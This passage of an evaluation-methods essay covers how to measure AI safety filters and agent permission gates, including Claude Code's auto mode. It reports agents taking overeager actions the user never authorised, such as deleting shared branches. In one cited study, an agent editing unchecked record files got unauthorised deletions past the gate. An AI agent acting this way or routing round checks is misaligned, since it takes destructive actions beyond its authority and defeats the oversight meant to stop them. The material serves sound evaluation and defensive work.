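| Actions that write data | 18 of 29 | 1,895 | 1.57 |
| Actions that are hard to undo or could leak data | 29 of 29 | 1,904 | 1.57 |
| Every action | 29 of 29 | 8,761 | 7.25 |

The new gate and the dummy gate both held all 29 harmful actions, so that result is meaningful only alongside the number of requests. The new gate needed about a fifth as many requests as the dummy, and only nine more than the simple rule about writing data. It held 11 more harmful actions than the simple rule, all because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak. The 29 actions exclude 18 other successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could not link to a particular action.

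They did not simulate the person's answers. Holding a harmful action for approval protects nobody if the person approves it, and someone who has just approved many harmless requests in a row may well approve the next one without reading it.

### Scoring delays, escalations and retries

C needs a clear rule for when a use counts as completed. Before the test, the evaluator should set limits on time and attempts, and decide whether a person will be available. The evaluator can then score the outcomes as follows.

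| What happens | Authorised use | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| The gate blocks at first, but the use completes within the limit | A = 1, with the delay recorded | D = 1 |
| The gate blocks every attempt | A = 0, one false block | D = 0 |
| The agent gets the same authorised result another way | A = 1, recorded as a recovery | does not apply |
| The gate escalates and nobody answers | A = 0 | D = 0 |
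| The gate escalates and a person approves | A = 1 if it completes | D = 1 if it executes |
| The agent gives up before it proposes the action | A = 0 | not tested |

**The agent and the attacker must get the same number of attempts.** Suppose a gate blocks 80% of all actions at random. One attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time. If the evaluator gives the agent five attempts at authorised actions and the attacker only one, the gate will appear to have a J of 0.47. With equal attempts, its J is zero on average.

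Whether a delay does harm depends on the setting, so the report should give the number of extra attempts and the time lost alongside A. Each of Policy-Guard's 175 temporary blocks would count as completed if the agent then finished the task within the limit. The delay was correct if the shop's policy required the missing confirmation.

An agent that gives up early can make a gate look effective. In one version of the help-desk test, the customer makes an honest request first and attacks afterwards. Without a gate, Claude Opus 4.8 handed the customer to a human before the attack began in one episode, and with Policy-Guard it did so in 19. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the number rose from two to 29. Hashemi Rad and colleagues leave these episodes out of the attack results and publish the count, which is better than counting them as resisted attacks. In legitimate episodes, they count any handover to a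 human as a failure. That rule suits an agent that has to work alone but is too strict where the policy calls for a handover.

If the test has no human reviewers, the evaluator can score escalations twice, once as if all were refused and once as if all were approved. In the table, every action that the gate or a reviewer allows is assumed to be completed.

| Forbidden action | Authorised action | C if the person refuses everything | C if the person approves everything |
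|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | passed | 1 | 1 |
| escalated | passed | 1 | 0 |
| blocked | escalated | 0 | 1 |
| escalated | escalated | 0 | 0 |

A gate that escalates everything scores 0 either way. With a careful human reviewer, the combined system could still score 1, but so could the same reviewer checking every action without a gate.

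## Evidence from systems in use

Real traffic contains the true mix of requests, including the routine ones that benchmarks leave out, so it shows how often a filter interferes with ordinary use. But real requests come without reference labels, and very few are harmful. Anthropic had only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions for its main detection test of Claude Code's auto mode, because each example required the agent to attempt something dangerous and someone to notice. Developers therefore tend to measure false blocks on real traffic and detection on a separate set of harmful items.

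### Auto mode on real work

Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary work | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

An action is overeager if it goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared branches of a code repository after a vague request to tidy up. The first two rows give a J of about 0.83. Because there were only 52 overeager actions, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, so J could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90.

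Anthropic calls the 0.4% a false-positive rate but doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 actions were harmless. Perhaps nobody labelled them, and all 40 or so blocks counted as errors. That would be a cautious method, because any correct block among the 40 would make the true false-block rate lower. With π for the share of traffic that is harmful,

block rate = π × H + (1 − π) × F

F, the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks, can't exceed the block rate divided by (1 − π), where π is the share of all actions that are harmful. When harm is rare, this limit is almost equal to the block rate. The block rate therefore shows that the gate doesn't block everything, even if nobody labelled any actions.

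Which actions Anthropic counted matters more. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 include the file reads and project edits that skip the classifier. Of the 4,000 actions from real Claude Code sessions in *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), only 2,110 would reach a reviewer. If Anthropic's sample had the same mix, a block rate of 0.4% over all actions would mean that the classifier blocked about 0.8% of the actions it judged.

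The block rate for the gate in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, depends on which actions are counted. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the gate reviews an action only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. OpenAI reports that the gate approved 99.1% of those requests and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. The block rate is therefore 0.9% of reviewed requests, or 0.07% of all actions.

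OpenAI compared the gate's approvals with requests that users had approved, but a user's approval is weak evidence that an action is harmless. In Anthropic's August study, paid testers approved 910 of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic adds that the testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

OpenAI's detection rates on artificial cases were 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for prompt injections, according to Claw Times, a news site. The site also describes a sample of 720 reviewed actions, of which the gate rejected seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three, but neither outcome shows whether the rejection was right.

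Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions includes only those that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. The 17% figure is therefore probably somewhat optimistic, as results are when a threshold is chosen on the test items.

A count of blocks in live use is easy to over-interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and calls this evidence that the gate is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if the gate blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Sessions like that would produce Gusto's figure even if its agents never attempted anything dangerous.

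The August study can't show whether auto mode discriminates either, because it included no harmless commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. A gate that blocked everything would have scored better, blocking 910 commands that the testers approved and allowing none that they blocked.

There is better evidence that the gate responds to authorisation. Anthropic tried a version that received the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found the same dependence in external tests. When the user gave the instruction, auto mode allowed every action presented, including kinds that it blocked when the instruction came from elsewhere.

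Trusting the user's request can let a harmful action through. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, auto mode allowed it, and the tool also overwrote the program's source code.

### The same gate on harder cases

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave auto mode a much harder test in April. Their 128 prompts asked an agent to cancel computing jobs, delete stored files, delete code branches or restart services. Each prompt named a ticket number, an owner and a part of the system to specify which targets were authorised. Very similar targets were off limits, such as a job with the same ticket number that belonged to somebody else. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

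| Task | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 | 0.36 |
| Delete files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 | −0.18 |
| Delete branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Restart services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 | −0.08 |
| All | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 | −0.01 |

The gate produced a total of 27 true positives, 115 false negatives, 22 false positives and 89 true negatives. Assuming the actions were independent, the 95% interval for the overall J is about −0.11 to +0.09. On these cases the gate did no better than blocking a fifth of all actions at random, whereas Anthropic's figures give it a J of 0.83.

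**The classifier never checked 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of those 93 were unauthorised.** The test environment kept its records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the records instead, and auto mode allows such edits without checking them. These unchecked edits account for many of the misses, but not for the low J. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, for a J of −0.02.

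The unchecked edits inflate even the best result in the table, which is for the job-cancelling task. Of the 51 authorised actions that went through in that task, 40 were edits. Among the 47 commands the classifier did check, it blocked 15 of 30 unauthorised ones and 6 of 17 authorised ones. This gives a J of 0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

**Some of the false blocks may have been correct under Anthropic's policy.** One of the examples in Anthropic's post is a user who says "cancel my job", after which the agent picks the job with the closest name. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the agent guessed the target. Ji and colleagues count the same action as authorised if the guess was right. Most of the false blocks also came from service restarts, often on live production systems, where auto mode's default rules are strict. (The agent often retried a blocked restart, and each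 retry could count as another false block.)

Generous relabelling would raise J, but only to about half of 0.83. Counting all 22 false blocks as correct would raise it to 0.30. Also counting the 51 unchecked edits as harmless, because version control can undo them, would raise it to 0.43.

Ordinary labelling errors matter less. A language model labelled the actions by comparing them with the list of authorised targets, and a person agreed with 44 of the 50 labels sampled. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would barely change the miss rate. The same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels, but random errors on that scale couldn't reduce a J of 0.83 to zero.

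The choice of items probably explains most of what remains. Anthropic's harmless actions were routine work, and its harmful ones were bad enough that someone objected. Such easy comparisons produce spectrum bias. Ji and colleagues put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. A gate often needs information about which jobs exist and who owns them to distinguish these targets, but auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches. Anthropic withholds those results to protect the classifier from injected instructions, and accepts that the classifier therefore can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

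Anthropic's own review of the misses found that, in most of them, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. When Ji and colleagues moved the tasks from a low-risk to a high-risk part of the system, the share of unauthorised actions blocked rose from 12% to 25%, but the share of authorised actions blocked rose from 9% to 35%. The classifier blocked more actions without getting better at identifying which ones were authorised.

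I think the two results therefore measure different abilities. Auto mode is good at separating routine work from obviously dangerous actions, but poor at deciding which of two similar targets the user meant. Ji and colleagues warn against applying their rates to ordinary traffic. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as the state of the code repository before a destructive command.

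### Refusal rates in production

Anthropic has also published figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests about weapons. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. That version screened only for chemical weapons. A version built by the same method to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well had a false-block rate of about 1.74%.

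For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues measured a block rate of 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the drop is only about 32% from the previous generation of classifiers, which had a rate of 0.073% in production according to the research paper. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers found serious weaknesses in them somewhat more often.

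Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The false-block rate can't be much above 0.05% under either definition, but the difference matters a great deal when working out how many of the blocks were mistakes. If harmful requests made up 0.05% of traffic, either a perfect filter or a ban on one small topic could produce the same figure.

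### Why most blocks can be wrong

Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is also called the positive predictive value. It depends on how common harmful requests are, as well as on the filter:

share of blocks that are correct = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 2.3% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

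An operator who reviewed those blocks might conclude that the filter was firing at random. But a filter that blocked at random, or blocked everything, would be correct in only 0.01% of its blocks, the same as the share of harmful requests in the traffic. The measure that captures the difference is the likelihood ratio, H/F, which is the factor by which a block raises the odds that a request is harmful:

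odds after a block = odds before × H/F

Here H/F is 0.95/0.004, or about 240, so the odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:42. A filter that blocks everything has a ratio of 1, so the odds don't change.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct blocks, this filter | Correct blocks, block-all filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 71% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.01% |
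| 1 in 100,000 | 0.24% | 0.001% |

The share of a filter's blocks that are correct can be interpreted only alongside the share of harmful items in the same traffic. When harmful items are rare, even a filter that discriminates well can have a low share of correct blocks. A filter that blocks everything will have a high share if most of the test set is harmful.

The likelihood ratio also allows a rough comparison between auto mode and people. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the August study and 0.4% of ordinary actions, a ratio of about 220. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and Claude Code users in general reject 3% of permission prompts, a ratio of about 4.5. Both ratios are imprecise because the rates come from different people and different actions, but the gap is large enough that auto mode is very likely better at detecting blatant danger, not just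 stricter.

Whether 4,000 false blocks are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does, however good the ratio is. In auto mode, a false block may do little more than make the agent retry. Mistakenly locking a researcher out of an account does much more harm.

### Reviewing only the blocks

Companies usually review the requests that a filter blocked, because those are the ones that are logged and that users complain about. The same habit causes verification bias in medicine. If only patients who test positive have a biopsy, nobody finds the cancers that the test missed, so the test's sensitivity looks too high.

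In the example above, reviewers who checked every block would find 95 harmful requests and 4,000 harmless ones. Because they would see only blocked requests, the detection rate and the false-block rate would both appear to be 100%. Reviewing blocks gives a sound estimate of how many are correct, but it doesn't give either of the two rates needed to calculate J.

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval has a related weakness, because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each of these sessions, which were from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, the harm rate across all sessions would be higher with auto mode.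 Neither figure includes harm in sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

**Random audits of passed items** work badly when harm is rare. In the example, the filter passes 995,905 requests, five of them harmful. A 1% audit means reading about 10,000 requests, and 19 times out of 20 it will find none of the five, giving an estimated detection rate of 100%. In most of the other cases it finds one, which represents 100 in the whole traffic, and the estimate falls to 49%. A single audit of this size is therefore useless, although the method is correct on average.

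An audit is more efficient if it samples doubtful items more heavily and then weights the results to correct for this. In auto mode, the actions that the first stage flags and the second stage releases are a natural group to treat as doubtful. Anthropic reports that the first stage misses 6.6% of overeager actions and the whole gate misses 17%, so the second stage must release about 10% of them, or roughly three-fifths of all the misses. It also releases about 8% of harmless actions. A reviewer who audited only this group would find missed actions about 7.5 times as often as one who sampled from everything the gate passed. A smaller sample of the other passed actions is still necessary, because they contain the remaining two-fifths of the misses.

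**An operator can also run a filter without enforcing its decisions.** Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% by logging what the new system would have blocked. Because the model still answers every request, reviewers can use the answer and the rest of the conversation to judge whether a block would have been right. Users also see no blocks, so they don't reword their requests in response and change the traffic being measured. Several filters can run on the same requests, so differences in their results can't come from differences in traffic.

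Running a filter silently provides no labels, so somebody still has to review a sample of what it would have passed. It also gives no protection, so the operator has to keep the old filter running. For an action gate, the evaluator can replay recorded sessions or let the agent act in a sandbox, where a wrongly approved deletion does no damage.

Planted test items make up for the scarcity of real harmful requests. Airports test baggage screeners by occasionally showing them an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. An evaluator can likewise add known harmful requests to those a filter checks. About 460 planted requests are enough to measure a detection rate of 95% to within two percentage points. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful, collecting that many from ordinary traffic would take about 4.6 million requests and a way to recognise every harmful one.

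The planted items have to enter by the normal route, and the system must not carry them out. In the August study, Anthropic changed only the text of the permission prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. The result applies only to the kinds of harm the evaluator thought to plant, so planted items can supplement audits but cannot replace them.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, tested Anthropic's auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had missed before. Detection improved, but Anthropic's account does not give false-block rates from before and after the change, so the classifier may simply have become stricter. Inserting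 closely matched authorised actions into the same sessions would show whether it had.

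## What a report must contain to support the claim

Studies of medical diagnostic tests also often left out facts that readers needed, such as who the healthy patients were or when the researchers chose the cut-off. In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors published a checklist for such studies, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD). Most of it applies to safety filters too, because a filter is also a test with two possible results.

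### What the medical standards require

The current checklist, by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, has 30 items. These would do most to expose a blanket refuser:

- a table of test results against true conditions, with the count in each of the four cells
- estimates of accuracy with their precision, such as 95% intervals
- the other illnesses found among patients without the target disease
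- the cut-off, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance
- the planned sample size and the reason for it
- the treatment of missing and unclear results

A report on a filter should list the topics and formats that the harmless items cover, just as a report on a diagnostic test lists the other illnesses found in patients without the target disease. Bossuyt and colleagues also warn against using only healthy people as controls, because this leads to spectrum bias.

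STARD covers only reporting, so a study can follow all 30 items and still describe a useless test, but readers will be able to see that the test is useless. An extension for medical AI, STARD-AI, appeared in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It was developed because much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had been published without AI-specific reporting guidelines, as the project's protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains.

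QUADAS, whose latest version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026, is a tool for judging whether a study's design has biased its results. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question, then look for bias in four areas: the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. They now judge each estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. That suits filter papers, which often measure the detection rate more carefully than the false-block rate. Reviewers using the previous version also checked whether the study had avoided selecting sick and healthy people separately. Most filter tests would fail that check because their harmful and harmless items come from different collections.

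The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives non-binding advice to companies seeking approval for a test. It treats sensitivity and specificity as a pair and recommends confidence intervals for both. It advises companies to use those terms only if they compared their test with a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease. Otherwise they should report "percent agreement", because two tests "could agree and both be wrong."

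Many published filter results would need new names under this rule. Harsh and colleagues labelled their texts with an automatic toxicity tool, and Qwen Guard passed about 54% of the texts that the tool labelled harmless. The FDA would call that figure negative percent agreement with the tool, not specificity.

Publishing a checklist doesn't guarantee that researchers will follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of emergency ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five mentioned following STARD in their methods.

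### What the AI guidance requires

Official guidance on AI safeguards focuses on whether attackers can get past them. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, recommends that developers have skilled testers attack their safeguards and that they gather evidence of effectiveness before relying on them. It also suggests testing the model with and without safeguards, which would include the filter-off run. But its main text does not call for results on harmless inputs, and a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack the testers tried. The closest recommendation is to consider the costs and benefits of each planned safeguard.

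*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, proposes five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessment and then decide whether all this is sufficient. The institute's summary of the steps doesn't mention harmless inputs. Its example of a requirement is that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to use the model" for malicious cyber attacks, and switching the model off would satisfy that. Developers using this method could easily add another requirement, for instance that the safeguards let authorised security testing through.

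The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises the duties as identifying, assessing, mitigating and reporting risks. These duties are too broad to settle whether developers must report false blocks. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network for AI measurement, excludes safeguard testing, such as refusal testing, from its scope.

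So the clear demand for results on harmless cases comes from medicine. For AI, the blog post *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* calls for both harmful and harmless requests in any minimum useful evaluation, but it is not a standard.

### Four claims and their evidence

"The filter works" can mean several things, some much harder to show than others. The following scale is a proposal and doesn't come from any of the standards.

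| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The filter can pass something | One harmless item that the filter received and passed |
| 2. It separates ordinary harmful items from ordinary harmless ones | Counts for both kinds, with J above a pass mark; dummy filters on the same items; a run with the filter off |
| 3. It separates matched items within each topic, format and channel | Matched pairs for each, with J above a pass mark in every one |
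| 4. It does so at the deployed threshold on real traffic | The matched results at that threshold; the false-block rate on a random sample of traffic; the detection rate on harmful items planted in traffic |

A single passed item is enough to show that a filter doesn't block everything. This is a weak claim, because it can also be true of a filter that blocks 99% of harmless requests. A filter that bans a whole topic can pass a test on ordinary harmless requests, but it will fail a test on matched items, which are harmless requests about the same topic as the harmful ones. Matched items don't show how often the filter will block users in practice.

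For an action gate, the matched items are actions that differ only in permission, and the authorised action has to complete.

No test can cover every combination. Even three topics, three formats and two channels make 18 combinations, which would require 1,800 pairs at 100 pairs each. A developer can reasonably test each topic, format and channel once, but should then list the combinations left out, because a filter might handle biology and encoded text correctly when they are tested separately and still block all encoded biology.

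The next table gives the basis for each requirement. "Inferred" means the requirement comes from the experiments in earlier sections, not from a standard.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Counts for harmful and harmless items, with intervals | STARD, FDA |
| A description of the harmless items | STARD |
| A statement of whether the threshold was fixed in advance | STARD |
| Reference labels made independently of the filter's results | FDA |
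| An account of errors and missing results | STARD |
| A run with the filter off | NIST, as a suggestion |
| Regular re-testing | AI Security Institute |
| Must-pass controls in the same topic, format and channel | Inferred |
| J for each category, not only the average | Inferred |
| Dummy filters | Inferred |
| A log of what the filter actually read | Inferred |
| Separate counts of the filter's blocks and the model's refusals | Inferred |
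| Harmful items planted in real traffic | Inferred |

### Fixing pass marks in advance

A developer who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can always choose one that the filter meets. Two of the biology projects guarded against this. Weidener and colleagues froze *RefusalBench*'s prompts before testing any model. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues wrote BioFirewall's acceptance criteria into locked files, and they report which planned upgrades missed their thresholds.

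The mark itself can come from the costs of each kind of error. A tool from the FDA (2025) does this calculation for medical tests. Its worked example is a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), used to decide which women need an immediate examination of the cervix. The disease affects 0.5% of them. A positive result should raise a woman's risk to at least 1%, which justifies the examination, and a negative result should lower it to 0.25% or less, so that she can safely wait five years. Dividing the odds wanted after a result by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio the test needs:

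ratio for a positive result ≥ (0.01/0.99) ÷ (0.005/0.995) ≈ 2.01

ratio for a negative result ≤ (0.0025/0.9975) ÷ (0.005/0.995) ≈ 0.499

The test detected 32 of 35 cases and falsely flagged 597 of 1,572 healthy women. Its positive and negative likelihood ratios are therefore about 2.4 and 0.14, which meet both criteria.

The same method works for a filter. Let H be the share of harmful requests it blocks and F the share of harmless requests it blocks. Suppose an operator expects one harmful request in 1,000, wants at least one block in six to be correct, and will accept no more than one harmful request among every 5,000 that pass. Then H/F must be at least 200, and (1 − H)/(1 − F) must be at most 0.2. A filter that blocks everything would not meet the first requirement, because H and F would both be 1.

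### A worked report

The guard in this example is invented. It screens prompts for a general assistant, gives each one a score from 0 to 1, and blocks at 0.62. Before the test, its developers published the threshold, the number of items and these pass marks:

- on ordinary items, the 95% interval for J must lie above 0.80
- on matched items, the interval must lie above 0.50 in each of five categories
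- on real traffic, H/F must be at least 200 and (1 − H)/(1 − F) at most 0.2, even at the unfavourable end of each interval

The marks for J are judgements. The one for matched items is lower because those items are harder.

Two specialists labelled every item before the guard received it. They disagreed about 23 of the original 523 pairs, and the developers report the results for those pairs separately. Dropping them without saying so would have made the test look harder than it was. The logs contain a different fingerprint for each item, so the guard received every item.

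| Filter | Ordinary harmful, blocked | Ordinary harmless, blocked | J | Matched harmful, blocked | Matched harmless, blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard | 285 of 300 | 6 of 300 | 0.93 | 450 of 500 | 151 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Block-all | 300 | 300 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Pass-all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, same block rate | about 146 | about 146 | about 0 | about 300 | about 300 | about 0 |
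| Keyword list | 216 | 15 | 0.67 | 265 | 240 | 0.05 |

On ordinary items, the interval for the guard's J is 0.89 to 0.95, well above the threshold. The keyword list scores 0.67 on the same items, which shows that they require little understanding. The list is almost useless on matched items, where the two halves of each pair use similar words.

The guard's J on matched items is 0.60 overall but differs greatly between categories. Each category has 100 pairs, and the disguised and picture categories mix all three topics.

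| Category | Both blocked | Only harmful blocked | Only harmless blocked | Neither blocked | J (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, plain text | 18 | 74 | 1 | 7 | 0.73 (0.62 to 0.81) |
| Chemistry, plain text | 9 | 82 | 1 | 8 | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.88) |
| Cybersecurity, plain text | 12 | 76 | 2 | 10 | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.82) |
| Disguised text | 93 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.08) |
| Pictures | 11 | 70 | 2 | 17 | 0.68 (0.57 to 0.77) |

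(The intervals use the Agresti–Min method for paired data, which adds half a pair to each of the four counts. If the developers had run each pair several times, they would have needed a method that allows for repeats, such as the mixed models that NIST demonstrated on 22 language models.)

The guard blocked 98 of the 100 disguised harmful prompts, its best detection rate in any category, but it also blocked 95 of the 100 disguised harmless ones. A one-line rule against disguised text would have done almost as well. If the developers had set the pass mark for all 500 pairs together, the guard would have met it, because the lower bound of the interval for the overall J is 0.55.

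Requiring the guard to pass all five categories makes it more likely that an adequate guard fails by chance, but not that an inadequate one passes by chance. A guard with a true J of 0.70 in every category would pass any one of them about 96% of the time, but all five only about 80% of the time. A developer who wants better odds needs more pairs. The result for disguised text is too far below the threshold to be due to chance.

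The developers then sent the same items to the assistant with the guard switched off.

| Items | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals, guard on | Total unanswered | Model's refusals, guard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary harmful | 285 | 9 | 294 | 240 |
| 300 ordinary harmless | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 100 disguised harmful | 98 | 1 | 99 | 62 |
| 100 disguised harmless | 95 | 1 | 96 | 35 |

On ordinary items, the guard blocked 54 harmful requests that the model would otherwise have answered, along with five harmless ones. On disguised text, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 0.27 for the model alone and 0.03 with the guard added, so the guard made the system worse at telling the two apart.

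For the traffic test, the guard ran silently on 50,000 randomly chosen prompts and would have blocked 215. Reviewers judged 46 of these harmful and 169 harmless, so the false-block rate F was 0.34% (interval 0.29% to 0.39%). The developers also planted 400 harmful prompts, and the guard caught 372, so the catch rate H was 93% (90% to 95%). H/F is about 275 (236 to 320), and (1 − H)/(1 − F) is about 0.07, with an upper limit of 0.10, so both ratios meet their thresholds.

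| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| It can pass something | Earned: it passed 294 of 300 ordinary harmless prompts |
| It separates ordinary items | Earned |
| It separates matched items in each category | Failed on disguised text |
| It does so on real traffic | Failed, although the traffic figures met their marks |

The traffic figures look good because disguised text is rare. Only 55 harmless prompts in the sample contained disguised text, mostly from programmers pasting encoded data, and the guard blocked 52 of them. The developers can still say that the guard separates harmful from harmless prompts in plain text and pictures, provided they add that it blocks nearly all disguised text. They set a pass mark for each category in advance, so they didn't choose this conclusion to suit the data.

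### Testing again after updates

These results apply to one version of the guard, at one threshold, in front of one model. Changing any of these can invalidate the results, as happened when Shire and Kim updated the language model behind an unchanged classifier. Providers may also change a model without involving the evaluator. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues ran their panel of language models twice and found that the deployed versions had changed between runs, along with some of the verdicts.

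A sensible routine is to run a few dozen controls every day and the whole test after each known change. Some of the daily must-block items should score only a little above the threshold. A plain request for a nerve agent might score 0.99, so the guard would still block it even if the guard's scores had drifted far down, and that control would not reveal the drift. HHS's *Points to Consider for Collection of Data*, US guidance on medical tests, similarly recommends choosing positive controls near the clinical cut-off.

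If the developers retrain the guard to handle disguised text, they need new disguised pairs, because they have already used the old ones to guide the repair. They also need to repeat the tests in the other four categories and check for the trade-off on disguised requests that HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers found.

### Objections to requiring controls

Over-blocking may matter little when the alternative is helping someone build a biological weapon, and a developer can decide to block an entire topic, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. But the developer should then describe the filter as a topic ban and report how many harmless prompts it blocks. In the worked example, the guard wrongly blocks about one prompt in 1,000 because of disguised text, or roughly 10,000 a day on a service with ten million daily prompts. An operator may find this acceptable, but can't weigh the filter's drawbacks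 against its benefits, as NIST recommends, without measuring them. When the operator wants to relax the ban, the matched results will also show whether the filter can block more selectively.

Publishing the controls lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. The usual solution is to publish a sample and the method of construction, and have an outside body hold the rest. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme began with image analysis, but the same arrangement would work for safety filters.

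Some must-block items are too dangerous to publish. *RefusalBench* publishes fingerprints of its prompts instead, which let an auditor with access to the prompts confirm that nobody has altered them, but other readers have to take the labels on trust. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues used safe stand-ins for dangerous sequences and still didn't release the stand-ins. Stand-ins reduce the danger, but a filter may treat them differently from real dangerous sequences. Matched pairs need extra care, because a published harmless prompt can reveal its harmful partner if the two differ only in the name of a pathogen. Ordinary must-pass items rarely pose such a risk, so the need for secrecy rarely justifies leaving out the false-block rate.

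Testing also costs money, mostly to pay people. If two specialists each spend five minutes on every one of the 1,000 matched items in the worked example, labelling takes about 167 hours, or a month's work for one person. Writing the pairs takes longer. A small developer that can't afford this can instead run a few hundred ordinary harmless prompts through the filter in an afternoon and claim only that the filter separates ordinary items.
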